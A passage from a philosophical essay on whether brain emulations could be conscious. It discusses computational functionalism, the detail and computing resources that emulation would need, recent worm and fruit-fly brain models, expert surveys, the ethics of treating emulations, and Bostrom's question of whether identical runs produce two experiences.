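As discussed with Bishop's robot, Chalmers answers in part that a system must also be able to respond correctly to inputs it doesn't receive. He also requires the system to have separate parts that correspond to the parts of the computation and affect one another in the right way. A rock with labels doesn't meet this requirement. In Kanai and Ma's example, *x* and *y* can be in four combinations and the input can be on or off, so a physical system has to get eight transitions right, including the ones that never happen. With 300 on-off parts, the number of combinations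 would be $2^{300}$, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

This still leaves some room for interpretation, because nothing in a circuit determines whether a high voltage means 1 or 0. Take a circuit whose output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. If high means 1, the circuit computes AND, because the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high means 0, it computes OR, because the output is 1 when at least one input is 1.

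But the voltages affect one another in the same way under both labels. A functionalist can therefore say that experience depends on this causal pattern, whatever anyone calls the states. Searle's argument then counts only against the view that experience depends on what the symbols mean to a user.

It is harder to say what should count as a part. Seth mentions a bucket of water that might briefly match the organisation of a brain if someone divided the water up in the right way. The philosopher Derek Shiller thinks we can exclude the bucket by requiring, among other things, that each part play its role through its own causal powers. But he also thinks current neural network models don't meet his requirements.

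### Which simulations would count

Kanai and Ma try to give functionalists a principled answer. They call their view intrinsic computational functionalism because the states in the computation must be the system's own, not groupings an observer has chosen. Physical processes must carry the system from one state to the next, and interfering with a state must have regular effects. Relabeling the states must not change the pattern. The present state and the input must together determine the next state.

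Their requirements sort the usual candidates like this:

| Candidate | Does it have the brain's organisation? |
|---|---|
| Film or recording of brain activity | No, because changing one moment doesn't change the next |
| Stored map of the brain's connections | No, because the processes aren't taking place |
| Rock with labels | No, because the observer chose the states |
| Lookup table | No, unless it has parts that affect one another as the brain's do |
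| Unfolded network | No, if the brain's lasting components matter |
| Ordinary computer running a brain emulation | Undecided |

They conclude that a simulation with the right organisation would share the brain's experience if experience depends only on organisation. As they say themselves, this follows almost immediately from their definitions. It doesn't show that consciousness does depend on organisation, and Seth or Tononi could accept the whole proof. The paper adds a clearer account of what having "the same organisation" requires, and a good reason not to dismiss a system just because someone calls it a simulation.

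Much like Maudlin, they hold that a part supporting a possible response counts only if it also helps produce what the system is doing now. This rules out Olympia's stopped copies.

The biggest gap is that Kanai and Ma have no rule for choosing between the several real organisations a system can have at different scales. For the computer with cells *a*, *b* and *c*, they could say that its organisation over every three ticks is as real as its organisation over one. They also object that treating transistors as the basic units of a computer is a choice made from outside, since a combination of physical parts might be a better unit. Defenders of integrated information theory reply that only the most integrated scale counts. Kanai and Ma allow for experience at more than one scale, so they have to accept that a human brain might also have more than one experience at a time.

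The conclusion about ordinary computers also depends on what counts as one component. Programmers often store a simulation's new values in a second block of memory and then switch between the two blocks, so the role of *y* would alternate between two memory cells. If those two cells count as one component, it is unclear why all the separate *y*s in an unfolded network don't also count as one. If they don't, whether a simulation has the brain's organisation could depend on how a programmer arranged its memory.

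## What a faithful brain simulation would have to include

Line 3 of the argument is about a *faithful* simulation, but every simulation leaves something out. Pilots can learn to land in a flight simulator, for example, even though it burns no fuel. Anyone simulating a brain has to choose which details to copy, and nobody yet knows how much detail a simulated brain would need to behave like a real one, let alone have the same experience.

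### From wiring diagram to molecules

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) takes its definitions from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. In the narrow sense used there, a simulation only has to match the original's outputs, whereas an emulation also has to reproduce the internal causes of those outputs. A language model trained on a woman's diary might imitate her style well, but if you asked it about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation of her brain would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

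Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished eleven levels of detail. The coarsest treats the brain as a set of modules that each do a job, and the finest includes quantum effects. The rough consensus at a workshop they held was that an emulation would need something between the fourth level, which has individual firing neurons, and the sixth, which adds the concentrations of chemicals in each part of a cell. A shorter version of the list looks like this:

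| Level | What the model contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring diagram | Which neurons connect, and by how many synapses | The strength and delay of each synapse, and how easily each neuron fires |
| Firing neurons | One voltage for each neuron and a strength for each synapse | The neuron's shape, its ion channels and most chemical signals |
| Divided neurons | Voltages and ion channels in each part of each neuron | Chemicals that spread between cells, and changes inside cells |
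| Chemistry | Concentrations of transmitters, hormones and proteins | The position and state of each molecule |
| Molecules | Individual molecules and their reactions | Quantum effects |

Most existing models are at the second level, so they leave out a lot of biology. Chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin change how whole groups of neurons respond, which is partly why food tastes better when you are hungry. Hormones from outside the brain have similar effects. Glia are usually missing too. Synapses also grow stronger or weaker with use, and a model whose synapses never changed couldn't form lasting memories.

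Research on the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, suggests that some of these omissions matter. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers switched on single neurons with light and measured how the signals spread between neurons, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't go where the wiring diagram indicated they would, because some travelled outside the synapses. But as many as 40 to 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, and worms still behave much alike, so some details of the wiring may not matter much.

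Many people who hope to preserve brains for later revival think wiring and synapse strengths are most of what a copy needs. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 22 people who work in that field. Of the 21 who gave a standard answer, 17 agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synapse strengths, not of molecular details. But people who chose to work on preservation are probably more optimistic than other scientists. The question was also only about memory. If Block is right that chemistry matters, a copy could contain all your memories and still lack the chemistry that makes a toothache hurt.

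### An estimate for a human brain

A rough estimate of the computer a human brain would need can start from mice. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of simulating one mouse neuron at 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory and 0.3 to 4 million arithmetic operations per second. Their estimates cover models with a single voltage per neuron and models that divide each neuron into five compartments. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, according to Tononi and Koch. If each costs as much as a mouse neuron, the memory needed is

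$$86 \times 10^{9} \times (15 \text{ to } 30 \text{ kilobytes}) \approx 1.3 \text{ to } 2.6 \text{ million gigabytes}$$

and the computation needed to run in real time is

$$86 \times 10^{9} \times (0.3 \text{ to } 4) \times 10^{6} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{16} \text{ to } 3.4 \times 10^{17} \text{ operations per second}$$

The memory requirement is harder to meet than the computing requirement. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chip holds at most 288 gigabytes, so it would take about 4,500 to 9,000 of them just to store the model. Running the simulation ten times more slowly would cut the computation needed per second to a tenth but wouldn't reduce the memory. The chips would also have to exchange signals constantly. Zanichelli and colleagues leave this communication out of their figures because it depends on the hardware and on having an accurate wiring diagram.

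These numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. One participant in Caviola and Saad's survey assumed that a human brain does about $10^{15}$ operations per second, which is 26 to 340 times lower than the estimate here. Human neurons may also need more memory than mouse neurons if they have more synapses. The estimate leaves out glia, hormones and chemicals that spread through the brain, so a simulation would need more than this if those matter.

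Getting the data would be harder than running the model. Researchers map synapses by slicing a dead brain very thinly and photographing the slices with an electron microscope. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, the pictures of a human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, roughly a million times as much as the model. Recent methods can compress the pictures by a factor of up to 128. The largest piece of human brain mapped this way so far is about one cubic millimetre of cortex. Researchers identified about 16,000 cells in it but had fully checked the shapes of only 104 neurons.

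### Worms, flies and mice

Researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986, but nobody has a complete working model of the worm. OpenWorm, which began in 2011, models the neurons, muscles and body together. Its virtual worm can crawl, but signals run only from the neurons to the body, so the neurons get no feedback about the worm's movement. Electrical measurements exist for only a few of the worm's ion channels, the pores that let charged particles in and out of a cell, and the project had to estimate the rest from other species.

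BAAIWorm, which appeared in 2024, adds the missing feedback. It simulates 136 neurons in fine detail, including 14 types of ion channel, and a body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm zigzags towards a chemical as a real one does. The modellers checked five representative neurons against electrical recordings and inferred the properties of the others from these. They then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from living worms, so this resemblance is weaker evidence that the model is accurate than it would be if they hadn't fitted the model to such recordings.

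The most complete model of a larger brain is of the fruit fly's. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) simulated about 127,400 neurons and more than 50 million synapses from a map of one female fly's brain. They modelled every neuron as the same simple type, with a leaking voltage. They took the wiring from the map and other values from earlier studies, and fitted only one number, which sets the strength of every synapse. They chose it so that when sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fired at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

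The model then predicted which other neurons respond to tastes, which neurons feeding depends on, and which ones make a fly groom its antennae. Zanichelli and four colleagues, including Shiu, report that 91 per cent of 164 predictions agreed with experiments on real flies. The model has only one adjustable number, so this agreement means that the wiring alone explains a good deal of these two behaviours. But the modellers assumed that neurons are silent unless something stimulates them, and that dopamine and serotonin simply excite their targets. They also left out direct electrical connections between neurons. And the tests covered two well-studied circuits, so they don't show that the rest of the simulated brain behaves realistically.

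Nobody can test the whole brain yet, because no one has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. In mice, researchers can record about a million cortical neurons at a time, around 1 per cent of the brain. The largest detailed wiring map covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons, or 0.2 per cent of the brain by volume. Models of mouse cortex therefore fill in most connections with statistical rules. Some teams have run simulations with nearly as many neurons as a human brain, but these test whether computers can handle the size and don't copy any particular brain.

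### A fly brain in a simulated body

In March 2026 Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae and then eats. According to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, the company believes this is the first time an emulation of a whole brain has been put into a body and produced several behaviours.

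Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the team, which includes Shiu, connected his brain model to an existing simulation of a fly's body. When virtual dust lands on the fly, the program activates the antennae's touch neurons. The brain model calculates the other neurons' activity over the next 15 milliseconds, and the program then reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands towards the body. If the grooming neurons are active, the body grooms. Its new position changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

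The brain model determines when the simulated fly walks or grooms, but separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, work out how to move its six legs. Eon Systems compares this to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel and pedals, without modelling the engine. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons carrying commands down from the brain, but the team used only a few and set by hand how strongly each one affects the body. The simulated fly also has a detailed visual system, but Eon Systems calls its activity somewhat "decorative" because it barely affects what the fly does.

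The lifelike walk isn't evidence that the brain model is accurate. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes another virtual fly that walks and flies realistically, but its controller is an artificial network trained on recordings of real flies and contains no map of a fly's brain. Eon Systems doesn't claim to have shown that wiring is enough to reproduce everything a fly does, and it lists hunger, learning and hormones among the things the model mostly lacks. Outsiders also had trouble checking the new part of the work. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported in March that the company had published code for the brain model, which was already public, but not for the connection to the body.

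A newer map covers a male fly's whole central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. It includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so a model based on it could in principle control the legs without borrowed controllers. By September 2026 enthusiasts had posted videos of the simulated fly playing video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) found that most of those whose code he could inspect didn't connect sensing to movement through the fly's own wiring. The fly playing Beat Saber had learned one song, couldn't play any other and hardly used its vision. In other cases a flexible program trained on top of the wiring was mainly responsible for the play.

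Mineault concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual flies aren't conscious. His first conclusion is well supported. A list of missing details isn't enough to establish the second, which also depends on whether real flies have experiences and which details those experiences require. But if these models are such loose copies, we can't learn much from them about whether a faithful copy would be conscious.

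The Decoder reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, within two years. Eon seems very unlikely to manage this, given how little of a mouse brain anyone had mapped by late 2025.

### Whether an emulation needs a body to work

Some researchers think an emulated brain would need a simulated body to work properly. An internalist could accept this claim, which differs from the enactive view that the body is part of experience.

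Zanichelli and colleagues count embodiment among the main requirements for brain emulation, although they say experts disagree about whether a model could leave out the rest of the body. One of their reasons for including it is that researchers can't compare an emulation's behaviour with the original's if the emulation has no way to act. Another is that a brain changes in response to what it senses, which depends partly on how it moves. An emulation that kept trying to turn its head and never saw the view change might slowly adapt to that and become less like the original brain.

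However, Shiu's simulated fly brain produced predictions about feeding and grooming without a body. People who are paralysed or dreaming also think without moving, though their bodies still send signals to their brains. Simulation avoids some of the problems that Cosmelli and Thompson raised about keeping a brain alive in a vat, because simulated neurons don't die from a lack of blood unless they are programmed to.

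The more of the brain's chemistry an emulation includes, the more of the body it probably needs as well. Shiu's model contains nothing that responds to cortisol, so it doesn't need adrenal glands. A more faithful model, in which cortisol changes how neurons fire, would need something to adjust cortisol levels to the brain's activity, as in Cosmelli and Thompson's vat. A few equations might do this instead of a whole simulated gland, but they would still be a crude simulation of part of a body.

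Leaving out the body might hardly matter over a few seconds. Researchers could test this by running the same emulation with and without a simulated body and measuring how soon the bodiless version's activity stopped resembling that of an awake, paralysed person. The test would show what keeps the emulation working normally, but not whether the body is part of the experience, because people on both sides of that question expect the brain's activity to change when the body is missing.

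### How likely experts think it is

Caviola and Saad asked 67 people how likely it is that digital minds, which they defined as computer systems with a capacity for subjective experience, are possible in principle. The median answer was 90 per cent and the most common was 100. The respondents included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 people in AI research and policy, seven professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The other four claimed no specific expertise.

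They also asked how likely it is that some systems of particular types could, in principle, have subjective experiences. The median answer was 88 per cent for brain simulations, 70 per cent for machine-learning systems, such as today's chatbots, and 85 per cent for other systems, including computers with brain-like hardware. One participant thought such hardware more promising than an ordinary brain simulation because it might *replicate* what the brain does instead of arguably only simulating it. Integrated information theory implies something similar.

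"Possible in principle" is vague, as another participant complained. It could mean that the idea contains no contradiction, or that the laws of nature allow it. Line 4 depends on the second meaning, and people who had the first in mind could reasonably have given higher numbers.

The answers also varied with people's backgrounds. The median probability that digital minds would exist by 2040 was about 50 per cent among those who study digital minds and 15 per cent among the forecasters, of whom there were only seven. People probably go into digital-minds research partly because they already think such minds are likely. Caviola and Saad recommend comparing their results with a larger survey, in which AI researchers and the American public both gave 2050 as the year by which conscious AI was as likely as not. That agreement may only mean that the researchers have no special evidence about consciousness.

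### Treating emulations under uncertainty

Someone who thinks there is even a 10 per cent chance that an emulation can suffer has a reason to be careful with it. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Sandberg proposed assuming that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treating it accordingly. Researchers would avoid experiments on an emulated mouse that would hurt a real one, or give the emulation a simulated painkiller. Pain relief could be easier in an emulation, because a programmer can block pain signals completely without the side effects of a drug.

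Sandberg argues for treating an emulation like the animal it copies, because being cruel to a program that feels pain is worse than wasting effort on kindness to one that feels nothing. This is persuasive for a handful of laboratory emulations, which would take little effort to protect. It is less persuasive if there are millions of them and protecting them takes resources away from people and animals who certainly can suffer. The rule also gives the most protection to faithful copies, and early emulations would probably be faulty. An emulated mouse brain with badly set synapses might have constant seizures or pain that no real mouse has, so treating it like a normal mouse could miss what was wrong.

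If a brain is enough for experience, and so is a copy of its organisation, an emulated human brain without a body would be in much the same position as someone completely paralysed and cut off from their senses. This might not be unpleasant at first, since some paralysed volunteers felt relaxed, but those volunteers knew the experiment would soon end. Mistakes in the program could make the experience much worse. If a programmer set the simulated carbon dioxide level too high, the emulation might feel as if it were suffocating, as paralysed people can, and have no way to tell anyone.

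The emulation's speed matters too. If it ran a thousand times faster than a brain, one hour on the laboratory clock would feel like six weeks. The McGill students started hallucinating after about 31 hours on average, and the emulation would get through 31 hours in less than two minutes of laboratory time.

Unlike the doctors of a completely locked-in patient, researchers could read the state of every simulated neuron. They could look for attempts to speak or move and give the emulation a way to answer, as Chaudhary and colleagues did with a tone. They could also pause the emulation while they worked out what was happening, and if experience needs a causal process, it would feel nothing during the pause. So anyone who follows Sandberg's rule has good reason to build a way to communicate, and preferably a body and an environment, before switching on an emulated person.

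### Whether two identical runs make two experiences

Researchers could run a simulated brain twice in exactly the same way, which is impossible with a living patient. If they simulated a minute of severe pain and then ran the identical minute again, would there have been twice as much pain?

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that two brains in identical states have two separate experiences, a view he calls Duplication. He calls the opposing view, that they share a single experience, Unification. Line 2 of the argument implies that the two brains have experiences that feel exactly alike, but it doesn't settle whether there are two experiences or one.

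Bostrom's main argument against Unification is moral. If Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would add no pain to the world, so the copying would not be wrong on grounds of suffering. He finds this hard to believe, and harder still if the universe is infinite, as it may well be. Chance processes would then produce every possible human brain state somewhere. Every possible pain would exist whatever we did, so nobody could ever cause or prevent any.

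Bostrom thinks it is fair to count horrible moral consequences against the truth of a view here, because the question of how many experiences there are gets part of its meaning from such consequences. He also has an argument that doesn't depend on morality. Unification implies that whether your brain produces an experience tonight could depend on what is happening in another galaxy, or on what happened there millions of years ago. Your brain might start producing experiences at 10:32, when it entered a state that no other brain had ever been in, and stop two minutes later. This seems the stronger argument by common sense, because it would be very strange for a distant brain to make such a difference without affecting yours.

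Zuboff, the only explicit defender of Unification that Bostrom found, imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. Surgeons swap matching pieces one at a time until each brain has moved to the other end. Zuboff argues that no single step moves you to the other end, so you must have been at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about who you are, and that there could be two experiences throughout, one at each end, whichever of them is yours.

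If Duplication is true, one experience must become two at some point. Bostrom imagines a conscious computer made of copper wires. Someone slides a thin sheet of insulation down the middle of every wire and component, where no current was crossing, and then pulls the halves apart, leaving two computers running the same program. Bostrom thinks the second experience begins when the insulation goes in, because a fault in one half would then no longer affect the other.

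But the insulation changes only what *would* happen if something went wrong, and Maudlin found it incredible that such a difference could matter to a toothache. Someone who agrees with him could say that the wires held two experiences from the start. But we could just as easily imagine dividing each wire into three or a hundred strands, and it is hard to believe that a thicker wire means more pain. This is a problem for anyone who thinks only actual events matter to experience, because they also need a way to count experiences.

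The question applies to real hardware as well as imaginary wires. Some computers in cars and aircraft run the same program on two processors at once and compare the results to catch errors. If an emulation ran on such a machine, Duplication would probably imply that there were two experiences, even though the engineers thought they were running one brain.

Bostrom then asks what happens if the insulation sometimes lets signals through. He concludes that in some such cases there could be a fraction of an extra experience, such as one and a half identical pains. There would be more of the same pain, equally intense, rather than a second, milder one. If this makes sense, it suggests another way to resist Chalmers's fading argument. As chips replaced Joe's neurons, the *amount* of his experience could shrink towards nothing while the uniforms went on looking bright red, so he would never be wrong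 about what he saw.
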